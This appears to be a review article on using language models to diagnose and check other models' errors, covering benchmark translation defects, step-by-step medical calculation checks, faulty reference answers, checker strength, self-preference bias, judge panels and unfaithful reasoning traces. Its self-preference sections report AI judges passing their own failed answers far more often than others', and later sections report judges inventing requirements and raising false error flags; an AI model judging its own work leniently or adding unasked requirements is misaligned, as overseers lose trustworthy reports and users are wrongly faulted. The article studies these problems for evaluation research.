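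The problem asks what percentage of the puppies have spots. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", for a total of 702 spotted puppies. Another 99 puppies have spots, and there are 900 in all, so the answer is 801/900, or 89%.

The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots" and give each dog 13 puppies. Only 99 puppies are then known to have spots, so the text supports an answer of 99/900, or 11%. The reference answer was still 89%. All twelve subject models scored zero on both versions of the problem in both languages, although several did well elsewhere.

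Sonnet 5 received the defective question and the reference answer of 89%. It attributed the errors to the subject models and labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese traces in the human sample as Collapse. The two groups of readers gave that label to only 4 and 8 of them. One reader, who had not been told about the defect, wrote that a model had treated Ibrahim's puppies as having no spots "because spots were not mentioned".

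The readers had the reference answer too, so Sonnet 5 wasn't missing any information they had. But its prompt told it to judge the trace against the known correct answer. By that standard, a model that counts 702 puppies in the total but not among the spotted ones does seem to have left something out.

This round accounted for most of the excess. In it, Sonnet 5 found Collapse 4.18 times as often as the first group of readers, compared with 1.17 times as often elsewhere (56.5% versus 48.2%). If Beesetty had published only the overall ratio of 1.81, a translation mistake would have looked like a general bias in the diagnosing model.

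Removing the round made the totals similar, but it improved agreement on individual traces much less. Kappa rose only from 0.093 to 0.180.

The translations had other defects. One English problem has eight vacant apartments in each of five complexes, or 40 in total, but the Chinese version makes every apartment vacant, which changes the answer to 500. Beesetty found this by checking whether the same numbers appeared in every translation. That check is easy to run, but it can't detect the missing spots, because the number 13 is still there. English questions can be flawed before they are translated, too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reworded 22 of the original English questions (8.8%) in a related benchmark because they were ambiguous or unclear.

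### Four checks and their limits

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models:

1. **Change the order of the tests.** If the most common label changes, report how many failures show any evidence of each category.
2. **Report the overlap.** If half of the failures fit several categories, a chart with one label per failure can't mean very much.
3. **Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases.** An early sample from six languages showed almost no difference in totals, with 62.1% for Sonnet 5 and 58.6% for the readers. Those languages happened to be the ones in which the subject models did best.
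4. **Trace any one-sided disagreement to particular questions.** This is how the missing spots came to light.

The first two checks on the list use labels that researchers already have, so there is little excuse for skipping them. But the list omits running the same model with a different prompt, the check that explained most of the disagreement. It also doesn't explicitly require a second human reader, though Beesetty urges this in the paper's conclusion. With only one reader per trace, it would have been natural to conclude that the category was useless.

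The study covers only eight problem structures, all in grade-school maths, and tests human agreement on one category, which the author invented. Categories such as "unit conversion error" may be easier to apply, since they don't require a judgement about what a model detected. Each group had just one reader per language, so the study can't separate the effect of a strict reader from that of a difficult language. Beesetty was the Telugu reader in the first round. The human labels also haven't been proven correct, so a match shows only that Sonnet 5 applied the readers' interpretation.

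It's also unknown whether better labels would change how the subject models rank. The human-labeled sample has only about a dozen traces for each of the twelve models, far too few to compare their failure rates. Comparing them would require human labels for many more wrong answers from each model.

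## What changes when each step can be checked against a known value?

Readers disagree about causes partly because a typical trace doesn't contain enough evidence to identify them. But for some tasks, researchers can know the right result of each step in advance and compare the trace with it. To calculate a patient's kidney function, for example, a model has to choose a formula, find the patient's values in the medical notes, convert units and do the arithmetic.

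### An early test and its earliest-error rule

*MedCalc-Bench* applied this idea to 55 calculators that doctors use online. Each of the 1,047 questions in its 2024 version comes with a patient note, a reference answer and a worked explanation. Most of the calculators use an equation, and 19 add up points for findings such as the patient's age.

The researchers sorted wrong answers into four types. In a knowledge error, the model uses the wrong formula or scoring rule. In an extraction error, it takes the wrong values from the note, and in a computation error, it gets the arithmetic wrong. The fourth type, "other", covers everything else. They classified each answer by its earliest error, because a model that recalls the wrong formula will probably also look for the wrong values.

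GPT-4 assigned these labels by comparing each answer with the reference. People checked 200 of the labels and found 89% correct, but the researchers don't break that figure down by type. GPT-4 was one of the eight models tested, so it also diagnosed its own failures.

Without a worked example, GPT-4 made knowledge errors on 35% of the questions, extraction errors on 19% and computation errors on 8%. With one example for the same calculator, knowledge errors fell to 20% and extraction errors to 13%, but computation errors doubled to 16%. The earliest-error rule is a more plausible explanation for that increase than the example making GPT-4 worse at arithmetic.

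### Four checks in sequence

*From Scores to Steps* replaces the single label with four checks:

1. **Formula:** the answer uses a correct formula or scoring rule.
2. **Extraction:** every value taken from the note matches the reference values.
3. **Calculation:** the arithmetic is right, whatever formula and values the model used.
4. **Final answer:** the result matches the reference answer.

An answer has to pass all four. Under these rules, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

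Checking each step can catch errors that the original marking missed. In one case, a patient has a sodium level of 127 and very high blood sugar, 527, which makes the sodium reading misleadingly low. The reference formula corrects it to 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2. The subject model used the wrong factor and did not subtract 100, which gave 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4. The original benchmark marked this correct because it accepted anything within 5% of the reference answer. That 5% is about two-thirds of the size of the correction, so even a badly wrong correction could pass. The new checks mark the formula wrong and the extraction and arithmetic right.

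Hidden mistakes like this may not explain the whole fall in GPT-4o's score, because the researchers also narrowed the margin of error allowed in the final answer, to 0.005 for an answer with two decimal places. It's unclear how strictly they applied this margin, since in their published prompt they tell the judge to accept answers rounded to the nearest whole number.

The judge is a DeepSeek language model, so these checks are still a model's judgments, although it has the reference for every step except the arithmetic. The choice of judge can change the results a great deal. The researchers built a system that looks up formulas and runs calculations as Python code, then tested a version that did the arithmetic in text instead. DeepSeek-R1 identified calculation as the first step to fail in 31.9% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 17.0% and GPT-4.1 in 7.0%. Ordinary software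 could have settled most of those disagreements.

### What a first-error rate hides

The percentages in that comparison are first-error rates. A step's first-error rate is the share of wrong answers in which that step fails after all the earlier steps have passed:

first-error rate = wrong answers where this step fails first / all wrong answers

The rate is easy to misread, because an answer that fails early never tests the later steps. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and for simplicity there are only three steps:

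| Step | Answers that reach it | Answers that fail there | Failure rate at this step | First-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 100 | 60 | 60% | 71% |
| Extraction | 40 | 8 | 20% | 10% |
| Calculation | 32 | 16 | 50% | 19% |

Sixteen answers are right and 84 are wrong. The model gets the arithmetic wrong half the time when it gets that far, so arithmetic is a bigger problem than it looks from the first-error rates.

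Now suppose a developer gives the model the right formula every time, and the other failure rates stay the same. All 100 answers reach extraction, where 20 fail. Of the 80 that go on to calculation, 40 fail. Fixing all 60 formula failures therefore adds only 24 right answers, raising the total from 16 to 40. The first-error rate for calculation rises from 19% to 67%, although the model's arithmetic is no worse than before.

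To avoid this problem, *From Scores to Steps* also defines "conditional correctness", the pass rate of a step among answers that passed every earlier step. In the example, the calculation step's conditional correctness is 50% both before and after the developer's fix.

GPT-4's results on *MedCalc-Bench* only partly fit this pattern. With the worked example, about 67% of its answers had the right formula and extracted values, up from 46%. That alone would produce more computation errors, but the failure rate among those answers also rose, from about 17% to 24%. This may be because the example helped GPT-4 get past the first step on calculators with harder arithmetic. A model's accuracy at a step, once the earlier steps are right, therefore depends on which questions reach that step as well as on how good the model is at it.

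### How the judge compared with experts

To test the judge, the researchers had two medical experts and two students from medical fields mark each step of 46 answers. The table shows raw agreement:

| Comparison | Formula | Extraction | Calculation | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 84.8% | 84.8% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Judge and experts | 90.2% | 78.3% | 88.1% | 97.8% |
| Students and experts | 72.3% | 78.1% | 66.6% | 91.3% |

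The judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, except on extraction. This comparison probably makes the judge look somewhat better than it is. The researchers report no kappa, which would correct for chance agreement. The experts' spreadsheet also included the judge's verdicts, which the experts had to rate after giving their own, and their instructions said that the final answers had already been checked.

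The judge did worse at naming the type of error. On arithmetic errors, it agreed with the experts 73.9% of the time, compared with 95.7% for the students. The students agreed with the experts more often in all six categories reported, though only slightly more on extraction (76.1% against 75.0%). So even with known values to compare against, a model can judge steps about as well as an expert but name the errors less reliably than a student. The list also includes unit conversion errors and missing adjustments, such as for the patient's sex, but the researchers give no agreement figures for those two categories.

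### A different picture of the weaknesses

For its error counts, *From Scores to Steps* allows several labels per answer, so an early error doesn't hide a later one. The table shows some of the counts for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 940 questions:

| Error type | Model alone | With formula lookup and code |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or distorted formula | 757 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 74 |
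| Missing value | 308 | 131 |
| Misjudged clinical finding | 305 | 223 |
| Wrong value from the note | 301 | 237 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 83 |

At first, the model's main weaknesses seem to be remembering formulas and doing arithmetic. Once software does most of that work, the two largest categories of error both involve understanding the patient's notes. The judge's labels are imperfect, but the fall in formula and arithmetic errors is probably real, because the model's accuracy on equation questions rose from 8.3% to 70.2%.

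This is more useful to a developer than a single chart of causes because it separates the problems that a formula library and a calculator can fix from those they mostly can't.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Checking a step against a known value only helps if that value is right. Before running its tests, *From Scores to Steps* removed 108 of the benchmark's 1,048 records after two clinicians reviewed them. One calculator's questions asked for a heart measurement in seconds, but the reference answers were in milliseconds. A model that correctly answered 0.42 would be checked against 420, and a diagnosing model could reasonably report a unit conversion error that the subject model never made. For some questions with negative answers, the upper and lower limits of the accepted range were swapped, so no answer could pass.

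*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, the 2026 audit, examined the code of all 55 calculators. It lists nine errors in formulas or logic, five programming errors, three wrong thresholds and three rounding errors. The count is slightly high, since it includes replacing an older liver score with a newer version. But some errors affected many reference answers. One calculator adds up points for a patient's illnesses, but a programmer had misspelled "liver disease", so no patient received points for it.

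Suppose a patient's correct score is 5, including 3 points for liver disease, but a typo in the calculator makes it give 2. A subject model that answers 5 fails the question, and a diagnosing model might report that the subject model misread the note or misapplied the scoring rule. A subject model that overlooks the liver disease answers 2 and passes.

Several medical formulas exist in more than one valid version. If a model uses the 2009 version of a kidney formula and the benchmark's answer uses the 2021 version, a diagnosing model may label this a knowledge error when the problem is that the question didn't specify a version.

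Faults like these matter more as models improve. The audit also tested GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, on a corrected version of the benchmark with 1,100 questions. GLM-4.6V got 198 wrong when the prompt included the formulas. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger OpenAI model, solved 140 of those. The audit attributed 29 of the remaining 58 failures to the model and 19, about a third, to faulty references or marking, and left 10 undecided. It relied partly on GPT-5.2-Thinking's assessment of its own answers, which could bias the audit towards blaming the benchmark. However, ten of the 19 come from one programming error in a calculator.

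As a model improves, false failures, or correct answers marked wrong, make up a larger share of its failures. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers. A model that solves 60% of both the sound and the faulty questions will get 380 of the 950 sound ones wrong. The benchmark will also mark it wrong on all 50 faulty ones, including the 30 it solved. That makes 30 false failures out of 430, or 7%. A model that solves 90% will have 45 false failures out of 145, or 31%. If researchers use a diagnosing model to explain all of these failures, nearly a third of the explanations for the better model will describe errors that don't exist.

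Other benchmarks have the same problem. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. That figure includes unclear questions and questions with several right answers or none, so the share with a plainly wrong reference answer is lower.

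The faults were concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and 33% had the wrong reference answer. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on virology overall, but between 86% and 93% on the sound questions. Those figures imply that roughly nine in ten of their virology answers marked wrong were to faulty questions. If a diagnosing model had been asked why these models were bad at virology, most of its explanations would have been false.

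Gema and colleagues also distinguish wrong reference answers from unclear questions, which is useful because they can cause different false diagnoses. A wrong reference answer can make correct reasoning look like a factual or arithmetic error. An unclear question, such as the puppy problem whose translation left out the spots, can make a reasonable interpretation look like a misreading.

### Generating the problem and its solution together

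*EngTrace* avoids many of these faults by generating its engineering problems from 150 templates. Each template is a program that picks realistic numbers, calculates every quantity, and writes both the question and the worked solution, so researchers know every intermediate value exactly.

A mistake in a template would affect every problem made from it, so three experts reviewed each template and solved an example by hand. Three language models had already screened the templates and passed 147 of them. In the first round of expert review, a majority of the experts rejected 15 of these, about a tenth, which screening by models alone would have let through.

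To find out why models fail, the researchers had three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models. The experts made six checks in a fixed order: whether the model had invented a value or equation, set up the problem wrongly, used a wrong formula, used a wrong unit, used a wrong sign, or made a calculation error. They stopped at the first error they found, or recorded that there was none.

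This is the reading that produced the multi-rater kappa of 0.912 mentioned earlier. The statistic, Fleiss' kappa, works like Cohen's kappa but averages the agreement over every pair of raters. The published counts imply that pairs of experts agreed about 95% of the time, when chance alone would give about 45%:

kappa = (0.95 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.91

This agreement is far higher than the human agreement in the AlphaDiana study, where Cohen's kappa was 0.472. The comparison isn't exact, since the tasks and category lists differ, but clear problems, known steps and a fixed order of questions probably all helped. With a fixed order, the experts may have agreed partly because they followed the same tie-break rule.

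By majority label, 87 of the 137 wrong answers (64%) were calculation errors, 23 were formula errors, 13 were setup errors and none were unit errors. The order of the questions can't have inflated the share of calculation errors, because the experts considered that category last. Seven of the "wrong" answers had no error, another sign that even careful automatic marking sometimes marks correct work as wrong.

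A correct diagnosis of a model's errors can be a poor guide to which fix will work. Calculation errors accounted for 29 of the 39 wrong answers sampled from GPT-5.4 mini, but when the researchers offered the model a Python interpreter, its accuracy barely changed (86.2% before and 85.9% after). This doesn't refute the diagnosis, because the model used the interpreter on only 18% of the problems. Letting the model reason at length helped much more, raising its accuracy on the full benchmark from 85.2% to 96.9%.

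### Slips inside correct answers

*EngTrace* also checks arithmetic without a language model. A program finds the calculations in an answer and redoes them from the numbers shown. For instance, it flags a line that gives 0.92979 to the power of 2/3 as 0.95300, because the correct result is 0.95263.

For the five most accurate models, the program flagged at least one slip in 0.6% to 14.3% of correct answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest rate and Claude Sonnet 5 the highest, although their accuracy was almost identical. Across all eleven models, the highest rate was 23.2%. An expert reviewed 189 flags and confirmed 171 (90%) as real slips.

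Part of the difference between models comes from how much working they show. The program could read an average of 5.3 calculations per answer from Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.3 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This difference is too small to fully explain a rate more than 20 times as high.

The models reached the right answer despite these slips, so a similar slip in a wrong answer may be harmless too. The program also found only 43% of the wrong steps inside correct answers in a separate set of 300 answers that experts had marked step by step.

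### Where computation stops

In the dosage trace, a program given the correct weight, daily amount and dose can detect that 77 kg is wrong and confirm that the multiplication after it is right. It can also detect that the trace never divides by two. But it can't determine whether the subject model overlooked the words "two equal doses", misunderstood them, or understood them and then forgot.

When *EngTrace* looks for a known value, it accepts numbers that differ from it by a common conversion factor, whatever unit the model wrote, because a correct answer may be in kilonewtons instead of newtons. An answer of 5 newtons could therefore pass when the right answer is 5 kilonewtons. The researchers tried a stricter rule along with several other changes, and no model's score moved by more than 0.8 percentage points, so such errors seem to be rare in this benchmark. A test designed to find unit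 errors would still need the stricter rule.

A missing value isn't always an error either. In one problem, the reference solution calculates two intermediate values, −1.3 and 2.6, and subtracts the first from the second to get 3.9. A model simplified the formula to 3x first and calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. Its method was valid and its answer was correct, but it never stated two of the three expected values. When experts reviewed cases where a judge model had ruled a value missing, they found in about a third of their readings that the answer's method didn't need that value.

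A program that checks only numbers also can't detect a wrongly stated rule. The researchers planted 60 such errors without changing any digits. In one, the trace defines a channel's hydraulic radius as its perimeter divided by its area, but the calculation correctly divides the area by the perimeter. The computed checks caught none of the 60. Four language models did better, but the best caught only 22. Some of these errors are arguably just mistakes in wording, since the calculation follows the right rule. In a tutoring system, though, a student could learn the wrong rule from them.

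Misreadings are even harder to check, because the "known" value may depend on someone's interpretation. A patient's note may describe several hospital visits with different blood results, and *MedCalc-Bench* acknowledges that it can be hard to tell which result belongs to the first day of admission. Some scoring rules depend on whether a patient has mild fluid in the abdomen, when the note says only that the abdomen was "diffusely distended". A program can detect that the subject model's score differs from the reference, but someone had to interpret the note to produce that reference. The two experts in *From Scores to Steps* disagreed about 15% of the time on whether a model had extracted the right values, even though they could see the reference.

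## Does a stronger model diagnose better?

Researchers usually choose a strong model to diagnose a weaker one because they expect a model that is good at solving problems to be good at finding mistakes, and because they expect a weaker model's mistakes to be easy to catch. Both expectations are partly right, but mistakes become harder to catch as the models being diagnosed improve.

Most of the evidence comes from a simpler task than diagnosis, judging whether an answer or a step is right.

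### Does skill at solving carry over to checking?

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, and each wrote 64 answers to each of about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then judged a sample of all the models' answers, including its own, without seeing the reference answer. The researchers recorded how often each model accepted right answers and how often it rejected wrong ones. The average of these two rates is called balanced accuracy, and guessing gives 50%.

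Across all problems, better solvers were clearly better checkers, but the link depended on difficulty. On medium problems, balanced accuracy rose steadily with solving ability. On hard maths problems it levelled off at about 65%, and on hard problems in the other two areas a stronger checker hardly helped. These results are for judging whole answers. Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between solving ability and locating the error inside an answer.

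Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stronger models did better mainly because they missed fewer errors. On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the two leading models, while the two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

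The checker missed errors in two ways. Sometimes it repeated the flawed argument and declared it valid. Other times it supplied a missing argument itself and credited the proof with it. The second pattern may help explain why models are so bad at labelling missing steps, since once a model has filled in a step, that step is no longer missing from the argument it is judging.

### Whose mistakes are easier to catch?

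To compare the answering models fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. Nearly all the checkers rejected fewer wrong answers from stronger models, in all three subject areas, and two reasoning models showed the same trend. Using a better checker didn't make up for this, since GPT-4o's advantage over a small Qwen model shrank as the answering models got stronger.

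The researchers' explanation is that weak models tend to contradict themselves or get basic arithmetic wrong, while strong models reason consistently from an early mistake. The two versions of the bookshop problem show this difference, since an answer of −20 books is obviously wrong and an answer of 20 isn't.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini look for contradictions, basic maths errors and missing final answers in almost 99,000 wrong answers. It found fewer of these flaws in the stronger models' answers. That fits the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini was itself diagnosing the answers, so if strong models' errors are harder to spot, it may have missed more of them.

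Two other things could exaggerate the drop from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B are related, and related models may miss the same errors. Also, a larger share of a strong model's supposed failures are correct answers marked wrong, and if a checker accepts one of these, the study would count that as a missed error. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole trend, since the trend holds across model families.

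The way an answer is written may also affect how a model judges it. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models judging maths answers tend to favour the better model's answer even when it is wrong. The researchers could predict 70% to 75% of the judgments from simple features of the text, such as parts of speech.

Hard2Verify allows a closer look at strong models, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions and also checked them all:

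| Checking model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest solver of the three, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and all three checkers found its mistakes the easiest to catch. It was also the weakest checker and missed most of the errors in the other two models' work. But strength can't be the only factor, because Gemini's mistakes were the hardest to catch even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions.

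Gemini was worse at catching its own mistakes than other models' mistakes. Its mistakes may have been harder to spot, since GPT-5 also did worst on them. Pandit and colleagues also found that Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's, which is a stronger sign of favouritism.

For diagnosis, the gap between the two models matters more than the diagnosing model's strength alone. A much weaker model's mistakes will mostly be the kind that are easier for a leading model to detect. If the model being diagnosed is among the best, no much stronger model is available, and the remaining mistakes are the ones the diagnosing model is most likely to miss. This is a problem for developers, who mainly want to know why their newest model fails. Counts of the diagnosed errors would probably also be skewed towards contradictions and arithmetic slips, because those are the errors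 a checker detects.

Nobody seems to have fully replicated this work with the leading models of late 2026. Naik and colleagues compared checkers but not the models that wrote the proofs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares the errors of a very small model with those of two models from frontier labs, but warns that strength may not explain the difference, because the samples and procedures also differed. Neither larger model was among the strongest available, and the study draws no conclusion about those that were. Checkers may have improved faster than errors have become subtler, but nobody has shown this.

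### Models that favour their own work

Several studies in earlier sections used the same model as both a subject and the diagnosing model. This is risky because models tend to judge their own answers leniently, which is known as self-preference.

One might expect clear criteria to prevent it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether a piece of code passes a particular test. They took the cases where an answer had failed a criterion and measured how often each of 12 models wrongly passed it:

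self-preference ratio = wrong passes for the judge's own answers (%) / wrong passes for unrelated models' answers (%)

When judging code, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures at 20.2 times the rate for other models' failures. The ratio was 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

GPT-5's figure is less serious than it sounds, partly because GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly and so made few mistakes of any kind. Its own failures were also harder to judge than most. When the researchers compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands and zero in the easiest. On the text criteria, 11 of the 12 models had ratios above 1, but only two clearly so. Pombal and colleagues found similar leniency towards models from the same family.

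When grading criteria leave more room for judgement, a model's bias toward its own answers can change a ranking. On a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of models did, after adjusting for its general leniency.

Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't stop models from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Seven of the eight still did so without the ranking criteria. Showing the models which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%.

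Whatever led a model to make a mistake may also make the mistake look right to it, which is a more likely explanation than loyalty. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. Each model checked wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

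Jin and colleagues also had the models solve the questions again without seeing their earlier answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. Having a model solve a question again is therefore a poor way to check its first answer. The models were small and worked with images, so the exact figures may not apply to a leading model reading a maths solution.

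None of these studies measured cause labels. Telling the diagnosing model that the answer is wrong keeps it from accepting the answer, but if it shares the subject model's misconception, it may still miss the faulty step and attribute the error to a later one. It seems sensible to use a diagnosing model from a different family, and to be especially careful with any chart that compares the diagnosing model's own failures with other models'.

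### Would several diagnosing models be better?

A panel of models can correct individual mistakes if its members make different ones. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues collected 2,458 human decisions on whether research reports and records of coding agents met specific requirements. They then compared the mistakes of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on the research reports and 20.6% on the coding records.

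The models erred in different directions. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was too strict and often treated optional conditions as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On the reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict one. If one model invents a requirement and the other two don't, a majority vote gives the right result.

However, an overlap of 16.1% may be well above chance. If two models are each wrong in 8% of cases, independently of each other, both will be wrong in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of cases and at least one in 15.36%. Shared errors are then about 4% of the cases that either model gets wrong. If Peng and colleagues measured overlap this way, their models shared errors about four times as often as chance would predict.

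Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found much more sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had to choose the better of two answers, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict, which implies an overlap of over 40% on the measure above. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

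effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

These three models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent models, so their agreement is worth little more than one model's opinion. Choosing leading models from different companies didn't help much, because they shared errors about as often as three Gemini models did.

The two studies used different tasks, which may explain much of the gap. Faulty reference answers could also contribute. If the reference marks the wrong answer as better, three good judges will all appear to make the same error, and when judges are wrong only 8% of the time, a few such cases make a large difference. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting some reference labels hardly changed the correlation, but that result is for a panel of much weaker models.

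Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent without necessarily making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But that panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The mixed panel did better on a second set of questions, about safety. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that a panel of nine models was worth about two independent votes, and that the best single model beat the panel.

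Running one model repeatedly helps even less, because it only removes random variation. Peng and colleagues got most of the benefit from three to five votes. On about a fifth of the coding requirements, gpt-oss-120b was usually wrong. It judged 10.5% of these correctly with a single vote and none with nine.

Several diagnosing models are therefore most useful where they disagree, because researchers can use the disagreement to choose which cases people should read. Agreement is weaker evidence, as in the tutoring study by Cohn and colleagues, so people also need to check a sample of the unanimous cases.

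### Do diagnosing models invent errors?

Of the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, 42 were correct throughout. The table shows how often three models reported an error in them, depending on whether the prompt asked for a verdict on every step or for the first wrong step:

| Model | False alarms: every step | False alarms: first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.3% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 47.6% |
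| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 19.0% |

Both prompts allowed the model to report no errors, but asking for the first wrong step still seems to have encouraged these models to find one, although GPT-5-mini raised slightly fewer false alarms with that prompt. With only 42 solutions, each false alarm adds 2.4 percentage points to a model's rate. Claude Sonnet 4 had a low false-alarm rate on the first prompt, but it also passed 41% of the flawed solutions, so the low rate isn't a sign of good judgement.

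Some false alarms come from the checker's own mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are checking. On hard problems, when GPT-4o rejected a correct answer, its own working contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. Giving the checker a good reference solution should prevent many of these false alarms, but it won't stop a model from adding requirements, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it marked a research report wrong for not explicitly calling a software filter "necessary".

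Stricter prompts catch more errors but also produce more false alarms. Naik and colleagues found that one strict, step-by-step prompt generally made models reject correct proofs and cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. They also used an automated search to write 12 error-finding prompts. Together, these helped gpt-oss-120b find nearly all of 140 known errors, but individual prompts raised false alarms on up to 37.3% of sound proofs. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) examines how models reason about security flaws in code. In that study, an open-ended check by a model missed errors in 86.8% of the records where fixed rules had found one, while a more structured prompt flagged too many errors at almost every stage.

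False-alarm rates vary too much to rely on any single figure. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such measurements, cites one model that rejected 16.2% of correct maths answers and a small specialised one that rejected 39.2%. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 5 of 15 correct database queries defective, while OpenAI's o3-mini accepted all 15.

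Even a modest rate of false flags can make most flags false when the subject model is usually right. Suppose there are no reference answers, so a diagnosing model reads all 1,000 of a subject model's answers. It flags 94% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones, roughly GPT-5's rates for whole solutions in Hard2Verify. If the subject model gets 600 answers right, the diagnosing model will flag 376 wrong answers and 84 right ones, so 18% of the flags are false. If the subject model gets 900 right, the diagnosing model will flag 94 wrong answers and 126 right ones, so 57% of the flags are false. The true share would probably be higher, because a better subject model's mistakes are also harder to catch.

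Researchers who have reference answers avoid most of this by diagnosing only the answers marked wrong. But they usually tell the diagnosing model that the answer is wrong, and the checkers in these tests were not told that. When the reference answer is itself wrong, telling the model this probably makes it more likely to invent an error. Researchers could measure the effect by adding answers they know are correct, presenting them as wrong, and counting how many the model gives a cause label.

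## Does the written reasoning show the real cause, and how can a cause be tested?

A diagnosing model may correctly identify and label a wrong step that did not cause the wrong answer. The subject model may have corrected the mistake later or never used it. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The trace may also contain another mistake that would have made the answer wrong anyway.

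### Errors that do no harm

A model can recover from an error without its written reasoning showing how. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers took traces that led to right answers, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Sometimes the model carried the error through to a wrong answer, and sometimes it noticed the error and corrected it. In other cases, which the researchers call "silent bypass", it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so the trace contained an uncorrected false statement that didn't make the answer wrong.

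Smink (2026), in *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined how often natural errors do damage. A scoping error attaches a number to the wrong thing, such as the wrong year, unit or group of people. A small DeepSeek model checked numerical claims against evidence and answered questions about financial reports, and an annotator read 79 of its traces:

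| | Fact-checking | Question-answering |
|---|---|---|
| Traces read | 38 | 41 |
| Traces with a scoping error | 17 | 11 |
| Of these, final answer right | 8 | 1 |
| Of these, final answer wrong | 9 | 10 |
| Error judged to have contributed to a wrong answer | 6 (35.3%) | 9 (81.8%) |

Much of the gap between 35.3% for fact-checks and 81.8% for financial questions comes from errors in traces that still ended in the right answer. A fact-check has only three possible verdicts (true, false or conflicting), so a model can use the wrong year's figure and still reach the right verdict. A financial question usually asks for a specific number, which a wrong input is likely to change. Among wrong answers alone, the error contributed to the wrong answer in 6 of 9 fact-checks and 9 of 10 financial questions. Diagnosing only wrong answers, as most researchers do, therefore avoids many harmless errors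 but not all.

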